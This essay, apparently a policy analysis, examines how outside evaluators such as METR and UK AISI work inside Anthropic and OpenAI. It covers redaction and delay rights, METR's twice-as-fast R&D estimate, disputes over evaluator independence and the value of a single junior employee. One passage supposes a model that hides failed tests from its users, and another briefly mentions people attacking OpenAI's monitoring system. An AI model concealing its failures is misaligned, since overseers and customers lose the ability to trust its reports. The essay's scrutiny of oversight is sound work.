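Anthropic lets outsiders see more than most companies do. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff use company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

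The first results came three weeks later. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on this for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

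METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how a developer can use a right to redact. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

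A company without a veto can't hide that an evaluator disagrees with it, but if it has a broad right to redact, it can still make the disagreement hard for anyone else to judge. Anthropic's reason for redacting is fair, because faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. But the details that would help a competitor are often the ones that would convince a sceptical official.

OpenAI set its terms for assessors a month after Anthropic. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

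Delaying an assessor's findings can matter more than redacting them. Suppose an assessor finds on 1 March that a new model hides failed tests from its users. OpenAI plans to release the model on 15 March and asks for 30 days to fix the problem before the assessor makes it public. If the assessor agrees, OpenAI can still postpone the launch, but if it doesn't, customers and regulators won't learn of the fault until the model has been on sale for two weeks. Some delays are justified, such as keeping a dangerous jailbreak secret until it no longer works. An assessor who can refuse a delay should probably ask for a reason and an end date each time.

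### A disagreement in public

METR's access to Anthropic revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

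The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters if Anthropic's rules require action at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

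There is no public sign that Anthropic reclassified the models or changed its plans in response to METR's estimate. METR published it only a month ago, and any change might stay private for longer than that. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was doing more of the work of building new AI, so the estimate supported a worry that Anthropic's leadership already had.

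### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges argued in September that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

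Gyges is right about authority. The staffing complaint also looks reasonable after November, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is very little for studying how a company of thousands develops its models.

The evidence for the complaint about independence is mixed. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant normally couldn't audit people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic requires its evaluators not to hold its shares, but that rule doesn't cover friendships. Still, METR told the public in its November reviews that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and had chosen a less informative description of its progress. An evaluator that mainly wanted to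 please its friends would probably have left both points out. METR's agreement that the risk was low is harder for outsiders to assess, because it depends partly on judgment and private evidence.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should produce much more public evidence instead of concentrating on verifying companies' safety claims. She considers it too early for that because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. With more public evidence, companies could copy one another's safety methods without legally awkward private talks between competitors. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the debate about standards, and anyone could judge an evaluator's work.

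On this view, METR doesn't need the power of a bank supervisor, because its work affects companies through the rules and standards that other people later base on it. Those effects would be slow, so a search for decisions that changed within a few months would miss most of them. METR's written evidence to the Senate in September about incidents with AI agents may become an example if it shapes a law.

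But this reply works only if the evidence is public. Cotra wrote that a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as she could. That isn't true of the November assessment, because the most informative evidence is mostly missing from it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has made the related point that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

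Outsiders also cannot check how much influence government institutes have. Irving writes that much of UK AISI's effect happens behind the scenes and assures readers that it is real. This is believable, since officials often take advice without acknowledging it, but the claim comes from someone who helped to lead the institute. Critics who think governments ignore such work have no better evidence. The charge that evaluators mainly improve companies' reputations is equally hard to test while so much of the exchange between them is private.

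### What one junior employee changes

Even a test that clearly changes a decision may owe little to any one of the people who worked on it. If ten equally productive people built Zero Energy in five months, nine would have needed about 5.6 months, or 17 days longer. So if UK AISI had left one junior post empty, the NCSC's warning might have come out on 18 December instead of 1 December.

UK AISI would probably have hired someone else. If the runner-up had been 85% as productive, as in the earlier calculation of counterfactual impact, the warning would have come only about two days later. A warning two days earlier has some value if it reaches thousands of organisations, but much less than "helped to change national cyber advice" would suggest on a CV.

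Timing can matter more when a decision has a deadline. UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra about five days before OpenAI released it. If the range had only just been ready for that test, 17 more days of building would have pushed the test past the launch, and OpenAI couldn't have used the results beforehand. In this case OpenAI gave the model the higher rating anyway. But if a developer were about to underrate its model, a delay of a few days might make the warning too late.

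Junior staff can also affect how much people trust a result. A setup error gave the models extra access to Zero Energy, so a sceptic can wonder whether the models could have broken in without it. Catching the error before the first run would have prevented that doubt. Junior engineers ordinarily build and check test environments, and an alignment trainee who reads the records of trial runs carefully has a fair chance of catching such errors.

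Most of the examples in which one person's influence is easiest to see involve senior people. Irving was a research director when officials asked for help with the Seoul Commitments. Only two people attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, so each contributed a large share of the result, but a company is unlikely to give a newcomer that kind of access. A trainee may reach such a position after several years, and the experience gained along the way could be worth more than the tests they run in their first year.

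Before accepting an offer, a trainee can ask the employer who received its last few findings, what decision each recipient was about to make, and what they did afterward. Some of the answers will be confidential. But a manager who has never thought about who would use the next test is unlikely to deliver the results in time for anyone to act on them.
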